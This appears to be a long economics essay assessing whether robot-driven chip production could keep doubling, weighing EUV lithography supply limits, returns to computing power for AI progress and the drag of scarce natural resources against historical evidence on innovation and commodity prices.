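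The number of machines needed depends on their speed. If a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, it makes about 590,000 exposures a year. ASML rates its current standard model at 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. At 220 an hour, a gigawatt would need only 1.2 machines. Fabs probably run well below the rated speed because difficult patterns need longer exposures, but the gap still makes Patel's figure uncertain.

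### Machines, memory and packaging in short supply

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. The figures below for 2024 and 2025 are machines sold, from ASML's *Annual Report 2025*. The rest are production capacity for the standard type, based on a July statement by ASML (2026).

| Year | EUV machines |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 44 sold |
| 2025 | 48 sold |
| 2026 | capacity of about 65 |
| 2027 | about 85 planned |
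| 2028 | about 110 under consideration |

At 30% a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years, but customers want more than that. In October, ASML said its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that it was looking for ways to supply more than planned in 2028. Some customers had asked about ordering for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

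Forecasts of EUV output have been both too high and too low. In 2022, ASML wanted to be able to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, as SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* reported, but it sold 48 in 2025. In March 2026, Patel expected output to reach only a little over 100 by the end of the decade, even with very aggressive expansion. Four months later, ASML was considering reaching that level in 2028. Its output evidently depends a good deal on the demand it expects, so its current plans don't show the fastest it could grow.

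Memory is scarce too. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which holds only a quarter to a third as much data per unit of wafer area as ordinary memory. Patel estimated that memory would take about 30% of the largest technology companies' capital spending in 2026, and that ordinary memory had tripled in price to about $12 a gigabyte. Switching AI chips to ordinary memory would yield more storage per wafer, but ordinary memory delivers data 20 to 40 times more slowly along the same length of chip edge, so much of the processor would sit idle.

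Enverus, an energy data company, names advanced packaging as the main short-term limit. Patel thinks packaging is much simpler than chip-making and quicker to expand. Both could be right, because packaging could hold up deliveries for a year or two while lithography limits growth over five years.

Chipmakers can also shift capacity from phones and computers to AI. Enverus estimates that AI used 20–25% of all EUV exposures in 2025. Shifting all the rest would allow a little over two doublings of AI chip production, after which it could grow only as fast as the number of EUV machines. Enverus expects AI's share to reach only about 30% by 2030, with most growth coming from added machines. In its main forecast, yearly production of AI chips rises from 1.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 25 in 2030, doubling about every 1.6 years. That forecast may be too low, since Patel says the United States alone is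 adding about 20 gigawatts of data centres in 2026. He expects about 700 EUV machines to be in use by the end of the decade, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

### Why EUV machines are hard to copy

An EUV machine hits each droplet of tin three times with a laser to make it give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. About 18 nearly perfect mirrors guide the light through the pattern and onto the wafer. The pattern and the wafer move in opposite directions at around nine times the acceleration of gravity, yet successive layers have to line up to within about three nanometres.

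The light source comes from San Diego, another main part from Connecticut, and the optics from Europe, mainly from the German company Zeiss. Patel says there are over ten thousand suppliers. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in many planes, then rebuilds and tests it there, which takes many months.

Patel gives several reasons why output grows slowly. Suppliers remember earlier booms that ended badly and don't believe demand will be as high as AI companies say. Very few people can do the most specialised work, and he guesses that Zeiss employs fewer than a thousand on it. New production lines for parts also take a long time to set up.

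The first of these reasons is already weakening as customers order years ahead. The shortage of specialists would disappear if, as Forethought assumes, AI and robots could do all the work. AI would first have to learn the specialists' skills, and Davidson and colleagues note that in chip research such knowledge often passes from master to apprentice, which leaves little written material to train on. But once one robot could polish and align a mirror, others could use the same software, whereas each human specialist has to be trained separately.

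That leaves the time needed to build production lines, make the parts and test them. No one knows how far an automated industry could shorten this, because the suppliers have never tried to expand on such a scale. The present growth of 30% a year is therefore a poor estimate of how fast growth could be. It mostly reflects how companies with human staff invest when they are unsure of demand.

### Whether chips would hold back the loop

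Some commenters on Binder's estimate that an automated economy could double in about a year suspected that advanced chips would be the main obstacle. One of them still expected fast industrial growth, but was unsure whether enormous spending could make up for the long lead times of such a complex industry. This commenter thought chips might become the limit after the fourth doubling even if they weren't at the first.

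Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that the industry can make up for long lead times by building more capacity in advance. He added that he had not studied chips in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry in his data.

Computing's small share of capital is a good reason to think that a shortage of AI workers would not stop the rest of the economy from doubling. At Binder's 130 workers per server, replacing the roughly 160 million US workers would take 1.2 million servers. At about 12 kilowatts each, these would use about 15 gigawatts, less than the country is adding this year by Patel's count. If AI workers needed ten times as much computing, they would use 150 gigawatts, or several years' supply at present rates. Even on Binder's central estimate, an economy sixteen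 times as large would need about 240 gigawatts, more than Patel's maximum for production in 2030. So the commenter's guess about the fourth doubling is reasonable if chip production lags behind everything else.

Forethought's claim needs more than this, because the chip production loop requires chips to keep doubling, about seventeen times on Earth. Whether each part of the chip supply chain can grow at the same pace matters more here than how much capital the chips need. EUV machines account for about 2% of the cost of Patel's data centre. If they cost ten times as much, the data centre would cost about 22% more, and AI companies would surely pay. But they still couldn't get an extra machine this year if its mirrors take two years to make.

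Binder also argues that the industry can build ahead, and we can test this with simple arithmetic. If capacity is to double every year and a fab takes two years to build, the industry will need four times its current capacity by the time fabs started today open. It must therefore always be building three times as much capacity as it is running. The table gives this ratio for other cases.

| Time to build a fab | Doubling every year | Every six months | Every three months |
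|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7 | 63 | 4,095 |
| 2 years | 3 | 15 | 255 |
| 6 months | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |

The argument holds up for yearly doublings. Having three to seven times as much capacity under construction as in use would be a huge effort, but the economy could support it, since data centres make up only about 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. The industry would still have to prepare years in advance, because chip output over the next two years depends largely on fabs that companies have already started. The first doublings after full automation therefore could not come much sooner than those projects allow.

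If doubling times became much shorter, the argument would fail unless construction sped up too, because no economy could build 255 times its working chip capacity at once. The delay equation implies the same limit. Fabs are hard to build quickly because their machines also need months of assembly and testing, and an advanced wafer then typically spends about three months in the fab.

Davidson and colleagues argue that the slowest parts of a loop need not set its pace, because AI can shorten long delays and because the slowest parts often contribute little to progress. Their examples of the second point come from software and chip design. The point is less convincing for chip production, because a fab can't make advanced chips without lithography, however small lithography's share of the cost.

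### Falling back on older chips

One way round the EUV shortage is to make 7-nanometre chips, which fabs can produce with older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. ASML can make about 130 of the most advanced DUV machines in 2026, twice its EUV capacity. Patel guesses that China could be making around 100 DUV machines a year by 2030.

Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing Dylan Patel, made the case for this by comparing Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, with the newer B100. At the same numerical precision, the B100 does only about three times as many calculations per second. Dylan Patel replied that the real gap is much larger. A large model runs on many chips at once, and data moves about ten times more slowly between neighbouring chips than within one, and even more slowly between racks. Older processes fit less computing on each chip, so more of the data has to move between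 chips. He said Nvidia's Blackwell generation outperforms the earlier Hopper generation by about 20 times when running certain models at a given speed.

However, Hopper and Blackwell chips come from the same manufacturing process, as Patel pointed out. The twentyfold gap therefore comes from better design and networking, and engineers could use some of those improvements in new 7-nanometre chips. His example supports the claim that chips are hard to compare, but it doesn't show how much performance chips would lose if they were made with the older process.

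Even a large disadvantage would matter less over time if the older machines were easier to copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older chip does a tenth of the work of a new one, but the supply of older chips doubles every year and the supply of new ones every 2.6 years. If both started in equal numbers, the older chips would provide more total computing after a little over five years. They would also use far more electricity for the same work, which would matter more as chip production approached the limits of the energy supply.

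The fallback makes it less likely that one scarce machine would stop the loop. It leaves open how fast chips could double, because DUV machines, memory and fabs also have long lead times. Binder has since become less confident on this point. In the fourth part of his series, on energy, he writes that robots and chips need much longer supply chains than power systems and might limit growth more, but are harder to analyse from first principles. A doubling time of about a year for chips is plausible after several years of preparation. Neither side has an estimate for doubling times of weeks that is based on how fabs and their machines are built.

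### How computing power becomes AI progress

Suppose that robots double the number of chips every year, and that each equal step in AI capability needs ten times as much computing power as the one before. Each step then takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, years, so progress is steady. Five steps use up the five orders of magnitude that Forethought allows for chip production on Earth. The table shows how many years each step takes if the first doubling takes a year and later doublings get longer or shorter.

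| Each doubling compared with the last | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% longer | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| The same | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 7% shorter | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 21% shorter | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Without construction delays, the last two rows correspond to a learning exponent φ of 0.1 and 1/3. A small change in each doubling makes the fifth step either a third as long as in the steady case or almost three times as long.

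The steps in this table are much smaller than the thousandfold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Five orders of magnitude contain only 1.7 steps of that size, which Davidson and colleagues round to two. On Earth, more chips alone would therefore allow one full step and most of another, which is hardly enough to tell whether the steps are coming faster.

Yearly doublings would also be slower than recent growth, even without counting better algorithms. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. Part of that growth came from better chips and from companies spending more on each model, and spending can't keep rising so fast indefinitely. But a chip production loop that began with yearly doublings would at first take about twice as long for each tenfold increase. If each doubling took 21% less time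 than the last, chip growth would pass the recent pace after a little over three doublings. If each took 7% less time, it would need between ten and eleven.

### Evidence on returns to computing power

Recent data fit the idea that equal steps in AI progress need equal multiples of computing power. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied the time horizon, a measure by the evaluation organisation METR of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long a person would need for them. Time horizons and computing power both grew at constant exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Using this finding and a model in which investment in computing also improves algorithms, Whitfill and colleagues derive that the two growth rates must be proportional. If computing power grows more slowly, as OpenAI's own projections implied, AI reaches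 some milestones much later. In one of their cases, AI completes month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than it would if the trend simply continued.

This evidence has the same weakness as the experience curves for manufactured goods, because both quantities grew smoothly. Whitfill and colleagues add experimental evidence, which they call limited. Their model also assumes that software progress cannot keep accelerating without more chips.

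A different assumption leads to acceleration even when the supply of chips grows at a constant rate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that the amount of computing power used for research determines how fast AI improves, rather than how capable it is. Quadrupling that computing power doubles the pace. Computing power doubles every six months, so the pace doubles every year even without help from better AI. That help also grows, until research runs ten times as fast on the same chips. AI takes about 15 months to get halfway from automating coding to surpassing top human experts in every field, and about three months to cover the rest. Without the growing help from AI, the same equations give about 21 months for the first half and nine for the second. These numbers rest on assumptions, not measurements.

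The two views can be compared by how much harder each step is than the last. If quadrupling research computing doubles the pace, a tenfold increase multiplies it by √10, or about 3.2. If each step is 3.2 times as hard as the one before, the extra computing power offsets the difficulty and progress is steady. If each step is only twice as hard, steady exponential growth in chips is enough for acceleration. If it is five times as hard, progress slows unless chips double faster and faster. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* has no such increase in difficulty, so constant chip growth is enough. Part of the acceleration in that model comes from AI improving software, so it isn't evidence that chip production is enough by itself.

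Returns to computing power could also get worse. Suppose the first step in AI progress needs ten times as much computing power, the next twenty times and the one after that forty times. If computing power doubles every year, the steps take 3.3, 4.3 and 5.3 years. If each doubling is 7% shorter than the last, they take about 3.1, 3.1 and 2.7 years, so most of the acceleration in AI progress disappears even though chip production is still speeding up. If each doubling is 21% shorter, they take 2.6, 1.4 and 0.6 years. An r above 1 for chip production therefore doesn't guarantee that AI progress will accelerate. It also has to be high enough to make up for any fall in what each extra chip contributes.

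In the extreme case, extra chips would stop making models more capable. They could still run more copies of existing models, so the AI workforce and the industry it runs could keep growing. More copies could also do more research on algorithms, but any further gains in capability would have to come through the software loop.

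## When rising extraction costs cancel the gains from more machines

Robots can build more mines, fabs and power stations, but they cannot make more land, sunlight or copper ore. Most of the equations so far leave natural resources out, so in them doubling the machines doubles every input to production. If resources don't double too, output will less than double, and better technology will have to make up the difference before growth can accelerate.

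### Learning against resource drag

A standard way to include natural resources is

Y = A K^(1−ν) R^ν.

Here Y is output, A is productivity, K is physical capital including robots, and R is the quantity of natural resources the economy uses each year. Doubling both K and R still doubles output, but doubling K alone multiplies output by only 2^(1−ν). The exponent ν is the resource drag, which measures how much of each doubling the economy loses because R stays fixed.

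Experience and research work in the other direction. If A rises as K^φ, where φ is the learning exponent, each doubling of capital multiplies output by 2^(1+φ−ν), so

r = 1 + φ − ν.

Growth accelerates only if φ is greater than ν. The table shows what this means for seventeen doublings if the first takes a year and nothing else causes delays.

| φ | ν | r | Time for 17 doublings | Length of the 17th |
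|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.05 | 1.28 | 5.4 years | 16 days |
| 1/6 | 0.05 | 1.12 | 9.6 years | 3 months |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 17 years | 1 year |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 31 years | 3 years |

Groth and Schou (2002) criticise growth models that rely on exactly constant returns to the inputs an economy can produce, because such models have a "knife-edge character". An automated economy with neither learning nor resource drag is one such case, with r exactly equal to 1. Even a small difference between φ and ν moves r above or below 1.

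Two reviews of the economics of AI reach equivalent conditions and expect fully automated economies to meet them. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out that natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that this share is not noticeably rising. If ν is that low, even modest returns to research are enough for acceleration. *Explosive growth from AI automation* finds that growth can accelerate even if doubling the capital multiplies output by only about 1.6. That corresponds to a ν of about 0.32, which leaves a wide margin if the true value is near 0.05.

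In the same paper, Erdil and Besiroglu are less sure that the margin will last. One new bottleneck, population, appeared as growth sped up about thirtyfold after farming began. From this they estimate a roughly 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold again. They then lower that figure, partly because land and energy use could still grow about a hundredfold. They think such a bottleneck is unlikely to prevent growth of 30% a year. But a hundredfold increase is fewer than seven doublings, and Forethought expects chip production on Earth to double about seventeen times.

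### Land, oil and ore

In 1817, the economist David Ricardo argued that farmers cultivate the best land first. As the population grows, they move to poorer soil, where the same work yields less grain, and profits fall. Ricardo applied the same reasoning to mines. The equation with a fixed R describes only some of the ways natural resources can limit growth.

Land and sunlight are fixed flows, which means that using them doesn't deplete them but their supply can't grow. The drag takes full effect only once the economy uses the whole supply. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Built-up land could therefore double about six times, but by then it would have displaced every farm and forest.

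If technology improves at a constant yearly rate instead of with the size of the economy, a fixed flow leads to steady growth. Trammell and Korinek show that the growth rate is then the rate of technological progress divided by ν. With progress of 1% a year, a ν of 0.05 gives growth of 20% a year, and a ν of 0.3 gives 3.3%. Today labour, which can't be manufactured, receives about two-thirds of income, so the same progress gives about 1.5%. Automation would raise growth greatly in the first case and moderately in the second, but growth would not accelerate in either.

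Oil is an exhaustible stock, because burning a barrel leaves less for later. Suppose a stock would last 100 years at today's rate of use. If use doubles every year, it lasts between six and seven years, and finding a second stock of the same size adds about one more year.

The owner of such a stock can sell a barrel now and invest the money, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. Harold Hotelling worked out in 1931 that owners will sell some oil now and keep some for later only if the price, minus extraction costs, rises at the rate of interest. In a robot economy, the interest rate would be close to the rate at which machines reproduce themselves. At Binder's main estimate of 0.59 per year, a barrel of oil in the ground would have to double in value about every 14 months.

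Such high interest rates would also make prices a weaker warning of future shortages. If investors expect a barrel in the ground to be worth $100 in twenty years, it is worth about $55 today at 3% interest. At 0.59 per year, it is worth less than a tenth of a cent. Even if investors foresaw a shortage, prices would therefore hardly rise until it was only a few years away.

In 1974, several economists asked whether a society could live on an exhaustible resource indefinitely. Robert Solow showed that it could keep consumption constant, even without better technology, by building more machines and using less of the resource each year. This requires capital's exponent in the equation above to be larger than the resource's. Solow also had to assume a constant population and machines that don't wear out. Stiglitz (1974), in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, named three forces that can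 offset scarcity: technical change, replacing resources with capital, and returns to scale.

To see how a shrinking stock changes the condition for acceleration, suppose the economy uses a constant fraction x of the remaining stock each year, so that R falls at the rate x. If g is the growth rate of capital, growth accelerates only if

(φ − ν)g > νx.

When growth is fast, this is only slightly stricter than φ > ν. With g = 0.7, φ = 1/3, ν = 0.05 and x = 0.05, the left side is about 0.2 and the right side is 0.0025. But the equation allows this only because it lets machines replace oil almost without limit. The economists of 1974 were also asking only whether living standards could be sustained, which requires much less than the continued acceleration Forethought considers.

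The Earth's crust contains vast amounts of most metals, but miners take the richest and most accessible deposits first. Later deposits need more digging, crushing and energy for each ton of metal. The economy can still get more metal by putting more machines into mining, so the limit comes from the machines this takes away from other uses.

### How easily machines can replace resources

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose the price of copper doubles relative to the price of machinery. If the elasticity is 2, spending on copper relative to machinery falls by half. If it is 1, relative spending stays the same, and if it is 0.5, relative spending rises to about 1.4 times its previous level.

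When machines become ever more plentiful relative to a resource, the elasticity decides what happens to growth:

- **Above 1**, the resource is dispensable. Its share of costs shrinks, and output can grow without it.
- **At 1**, production always needs some of the resource, but an ever smaller amount per machine is enough. Its cost share stays fixed at ν, as in the equation above.
- **Below 1**, the resource's cost share climbs towards 100%, and extra machines eventually add almost nothing.

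Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal showed in 1974 that if this elasticity is below 1 and there is no technical progress, a finite resource stock can support only a finite total amount of production over all time, however many machines a society builds.

Trammell and Korinek also consider an elasticity below 1. In the long run, output then grows only as fast as technology makes each unit of the resource more productive. But they still expect growth to accelerate for a substantial period first, until the resource's share has risen far enough to reverse the condition.

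The length of that period depends heavily on the elasticity. In the table, the supply of resources is fixed, their cost share starts at 5%, and technology improves the use of machines and resources equally. Acceleration ends when the resources' cost share reaches φ.

| Elasticity of substitution | Doublings of machinery before acceleration ends, φ = 1/6 | φ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
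| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 7.7 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 29 |
| 1 or more | no end | no end |

Resources would barely slow the chip production loop at an elasticity of 0.9, but at 0.5 the acceleration would end after two or three doublings, even though every row starts with the same small cost share.

Studies cited by Trammell and Korinek often find elasticities well below 1 in the short run and much higher ones in the long run. It takes time to replace old equipment and to design products that use less of a scarce material. Trammell and Korinek take this difference as a sign that the resource share has stayed low only because people have kept developing resource-saving technology.

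It is unclear whether short-run or long-run elasticities are the better guide to an automated economy, which could double twenty times in the twenty years that might count as a long period today. Part of the adjustment would be faster than it is now, because most equipment would be new and builders could choose designs suited to current prices. They could switch quickly to alternatives that engineers already understood, but inventing and testing unfamiliar ones might still take years.

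What replaces the scarce resource also matters. Aluminium can replace copper in many wires, and a commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that companies already turn gas and coal into oil. These substitutions make a shortage of one material much less serious, but they increase demand for another. Even when aluminium easily replaces copper, the elasticity of substitution between machines and materials as a whole can be low.

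Machines are made of materials, which limits how far machines can replace materials. *The Role of Technological Change* (Ayres and Miller, 1980) treats knowledge as an effective substitute for scarce resources, because it lets people use them more efficiently. But some of the resource must always be built into capital, and some must replace what wears out, so efficiency has an upper limit. With a fixed supply and an elasticity of 1, each machine would contain about 1/130,000 as much material after seventeen doublings. No engineer could build a working motor or crane with so little material. A fixed supply therefore allows seventeen doublings only if machines can nearly do without the resource.

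### What a small cost share can hide

The main reason to think ν is small is that natural resources receive a low share of income. But that share equals ν over many doublings only if the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. Otherwise, it equals ν only for the next small increase.

The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a small productivity change in one industry affects total output in proportion to the industry's sales relative to GDP. Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4% of US GDP, so the same small productivity loss in either should reduce total output equally. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows that the rule can fail badly for large changes. Losing most of the electricity supply would be far worse than losing most of Walmart, because other shops can sell groceries but few factories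 can run without power.

The simulations show the same pattern for oil and construction. Construction is the larger industry, so a small loss of productivity does more harm there, but a very large loss does more harm in oil and gas.

The oil crises of the 1970s show how quickly a cost share can change. World spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, while production fell about 13% below its trend. Baqaee and Farhi calculate a loss of 0.23% of world output using the 1972 share, but 0.61% using the average of the two shares, 4.7%.

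The size of the loss is uncertain because nobody directly observed the supply shock. In an earlier draft, Baqaee and Farhi (2017) put the two figures at 0.7% and 2.4%. The ratio between the figures is more reliable because it depends mainly on how much the cost share rose.

If the shortfall in production alone had caused that price rise, the elasticity of substitution between oil and everything else would have been below 0.1 over those years. Political fears and expectations probably raised the price too, so this estimate is rough. But a robot economy with a fixed oil supply would face a far larger shortfall. After the number of machines doubled once, it would have half as much oil per machine, and after five doublings, about 3%.

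The same episode gives some reason for optimism. Even the larger estimates amount to a few percent of output at most, and by 1986 oil's share of world GDP was back to its level before the crisis. People adjusted, but it took more than a decade. An economy that doubled every year would have doubled about thirteen times in that period.

Growth can also slow gradually as industries whose productivity rises slowly take up a larger share of spending. This happens when other industries can't easily do without their products, and economists call it Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that US productivity rose by 68% between 1948 and 2014, but would have risen by 87% if every industry had kept its 1948 share. Mining could have the same effect if poorer deposits offset most of its technical progress.

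### When extraction takes half of output

A simple example shows how a small cost can come to dominate an economy. Suppose extraction takes 1% of output today, and the economy needs materials in proportion to its size, measured by the quantity of machines. As the best deposits run out, the cost of each ton rises in proportion to either the economy's size or the square root of that size. The table shows extraction's share of output.

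| Doublings of the economy | Cost per ton rises in proportion to size | Cost per ton rises with the square root of size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 4 | 16% | 4% |
| 6 | 64% | 8% |
| 8 | impossible | 16% |
| 10 | – | 32% |
| 12 | – | 64% |

Extraction takes half of output after about 5.6 doublings in the proportional case and about 11.3 in the square-root case. Both are fewer than the seventeen doublings Forethought expects.

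The drag becomes serious well before extraction uses up all output. In the proportional case, the first doubling of machines multiplies the output left after extraction by 1.98, so ν is about 0.015. The fifth doubling multiplies it by 1.62 (ν of about 0.3), and the sixth by only 1.06 (ν of about 0.9). With a φ of 1/3, growth would accelerate for about five doublings and then slow sharply. In the square-root case, it would accelerate for about eleven doublings.

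Innovation can counter rising extraction costs in two ways. If it makes every machine more productive, in mines and elsewhere, extraction's share stays the same but total output rises, a gain that is part of φ. If it improves mining in particular, it slows the rise in extraction's share and so keeps ν low.

For extraction to stay at 1% of output, better mining methods must offset the rise in cost per ton from poorer deposits. In the square-root case, each doubling of the economy raises that cost by 41%, so innovation has to cut it by 29% per doubling. In the proportional case, innovation has to halve the cost per doubling. Innovation that falls a little short can still delay the problem for a long time. If it cuts costs by 20% per doubling in the square-root case, extraction takes only about 8% of output after seventeen doublings.

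To keep metals from getting more expensive, innovation must offset the rise in extraction costs over each doubling of the economy. Suppose better methods cut mining costs by 2% a year. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, and in that time innovation cuts costs by nearly 40%. This more than offsets the 41% increase from poorer deposits, so metals get cheaper. If the economy doubles every year and mining methods still improve by 2% a year, innovation offsets almost none of the increase, and extraction takes half of output after about twelve doublings.

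Forethought accepts that innovation will eventually stop making up for scarcity, but only once the materials on Earth or in the solar system have been used up. In the example, acceleration ends while plenty of ore is still in the ground, because extracting it takes too many machines.

### Steel mills that need more machines

The percentages above are probably too high for the last few doublings. They are based on the assumption that the economy needs materials in proportion to its size, even when extraction takes most of its output. But an economy in that position builds fewer new machines, so it needs less metal. The earlier example of an economy that makes only machines and steel allows for this.

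In that example, the self-reproduction rate λ is about 0.89 per year. Suppose poorer ore means steelmaking ties up more machines, while the number that wear out per unit of steel stays the same.

| Machines tied up in steelmaking, compared with the original example | λ per year | Doubling time | Share of all machines in steelmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.89 | 9 months | 9% |
| 2 times | 0.82 | 10 months | 17% |
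| 10 times | 0.49 | 17 months | 50% |
| 20 times | 0.33 | 25 months | 67% |

Doubling the number of machines needed to make steel has little effect because steelmaking initially uses only 9% of all machines. With a tenfold increase, the economy takes almost twice as long to double. If the extra machines also wore out at the same rate as the old ones, λ would be 0.80 in the second row and 0.40 in the third.

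A single increase of this kind lowers the growth rate only once. Growth keeps slowing only if the number of machines needed to make a ton of steel keeps rising. The next table assumes that this number doubles each time the economy doubles. The last column adds learning for every machine, with a φ of 1/3.

| Doublings of the economy | λ without learning | λ with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
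| 1 | 0.82 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Growth speeds up for two doublings, then slows. An observer in the first two years might conclude that innovation was easily outpacing scarcity. If the machinery needed to make a given amount of steel rose by only 41% per doubling, growth would keep speeding up until the ninth doubling.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* runs a similar test on US data by multiplying the capital needed for all mining and drilling. With emergency working hours and the cost of robots and computing included, the growth rate is 0.79 per year before any increase in extraction capital. It falls to about 0.70 if extraction needs twice as much capital, 0.50 at five times, 0.32 at ten times and 0.17 at twenty times. The economy would still double about every two years at ten times the capital and about every four years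 at twenty times.

Oil and gas account for most of these losses. If each doubling of the economy doubled the capital needed for all extraction, the first doubling would bring a drag of about 0.18. If only metals and other non-fuel minerals became harder to extract, the drag would be about 0.03. The drag would grow as mining took up more of the economy's capital. Once extraction needed ten to twenty times as much capital as today, it would be roughly 0.25 for non-fuel minerals alone and 0.95 for all extraction. A φ of 1/3 could outweigh a drag of 0.25 but not one of 0.95.

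## What history shows about innovation and scarce raw materials

Forethought expects the resource drag to stay small because innovation has more than compensated for scarce raw materials in the past. Davidson and Hadshar go further, writing that resource bottlenecks "have never capped GDP growth", because people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes and became better at mining. They see no reason for this to change just as robots overtake human workers, but they call the question important for further research.

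### Three failed predictions

In 1798, the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles about every 25 years, while farmers can add only about the same amount of food in each of those periods. World population has since doubled three times, from about one billion to eight, and people eat better now. English farmers grow about ten times as much on the same land as they did four centuries ago, and average yields worldwide have tripled in six decades, according to Our World in Data (2025).

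The economist William Stanley Jevons made a similar argument about coal in 1865. Britain's coal use was growing by 3.5% a year, which would have taken it from 84 million tons in 1861 to 2.6 billion in 1961. Jevons thought this impossible and expected deeper, costlier mines to end Britain's industrial growth. He was right that coal use could not keep growing at that rate, and British output peaked in 1913 at about 290 million tons. But Britain kept getting richer, with better engines and later with oil and gas.

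*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 computer study by Donella Meadows and colleagues, listed how long known reserves of various materials would last. Reserves are deposits that can be mined profitably today. The study listed 308 million tons of copper, which would last 36 years at constant use or 21 years if use grew by 4.6% a year. With the same growth and five times the reserves, copper would last 48 years. The study used these numbers to illustrate exponential growth, but many readers took them for forecasts. The world has since mined roughly twice the listed amount of copper, yet reserves have grown. *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth*, a working paper by Schwerhoff and Stuermer (2015, revised 2019), uses 2018 figures that show copper reserves of about 800 million tons.

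Copper lasted partly because of innovation and exploration, but also because output grew by only about 2% a year between 1990 and 2010, less than half the rate in the 1972 calculation. Jevons's coal problem also eased partly because demand stopped growing. Slower growth could not help the chip production loop in this way, because the loop needs growth to speed up. If copper use doubled every year, the reserves of 1972 would last less than five years, and reserves five times as large would last seven.

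### How Britain came to depend less on land

Malthus described the centuries before 1798 better than those that followed. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated productivity in England from 1250 to 1870 using wages and population. When plague killed many workers, the survivors had more land each, so wages rose without any improvement in methods. But if wages were higher than they had been earlier at the same population, productivity must have risen.

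By this measure, productivity did not grow before 1600. It then grew by about 2% per decade until 1800 and by about 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. Much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution came from land becoming less important in production rather than from faster progress in methods.

In the earlier equation, this is a fall in the resource drag ν. If land's exponent dropped from 0.4 to 0.1, to use invented numbers, doubling everything except land would multiply output by 1.87 instead of 1.52. Forethought can therefore cite Britain as a good example of an economy that escaped its main natural constraint while growing.

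However, for at least 350 years before the escape, a larger population meant lower wages, so scarcity has held economies back in the past. Britain also relieved its shortage of land partly by replacing firewood, which had needed forests, with coal, and by importing cotton, timber and grain. Imports can't relieve a shortage of land for the world as a whole.

### Extraction costs and prices

In *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), the economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse measured how much labour and capital US producers needed for each unit of output between 1870 and 1957. The amount fell by more than three-quarters for minerals and by about half for farm products, and rose only for timber. They concluded that resources had not become scarcer (Kirchner 2025, *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*).

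Their measure adds labour and capital together, so it also counts progress that saved labour by using more machinery. Binder's historical calculations suggest that such progress would do little for an economy run by robots.

Price data cover more materials and a much longer period. Jacks (2017), in *From Boom to Bust*, collected prices for 40 commodities from 1850 to 2015. Adjusted for US inflation and weighted by the value of production in 1975, these prices rose by 34% from 1950 to 2015. The latest update (Jacks, 2024) covers 42 commodities up to 2023, by which time prices had risen by 41% since 1900, 47% since 1950 and 16% since 1975.

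The average hides large differences between materials.

| Long-run trend in real price, up to 2015 | Commodities |
|---|---|
| Up since 1900 | Oil, natural gas, precious metals, chromium, manganese |
| Mixed at first, up since 1950 | Copper, nickel, potash |
| Up, but lower than in the 1970s | Coal, steel |
| Down since 1900 | Grains and most other crops, aluminium, bauxite, iron ore, lead, sulphur |

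Jacks finds that goods people grow have become cheaper, while those they take out of the ground have on the whole become more expensive. The rise in the second group is much weaker without oil, gas and coal. Brian Potter's review of more than a hundred commodities, quoted by (Roughly) Daily in 2026, similarly found that farm goods got cheaper and fossil fuels got slightly more expensive. Minerals tended to get slightly cheaper, but with a lot of variation.

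Schwerhoff and Stuermer reach a more optimistic result using prices for 65 non-renewable resources from 1700 to 2018. Their average price shows no trend, although oil and gas prices have risen since the 1970s. They weight every resource equally, whereas oil alone makes up nearly a quarter of the 1975 weights in Jacks's index. Production weights are better for estimating how much scarcity costs the economy, and equal weights for judging whether a typical material has become scarcer.

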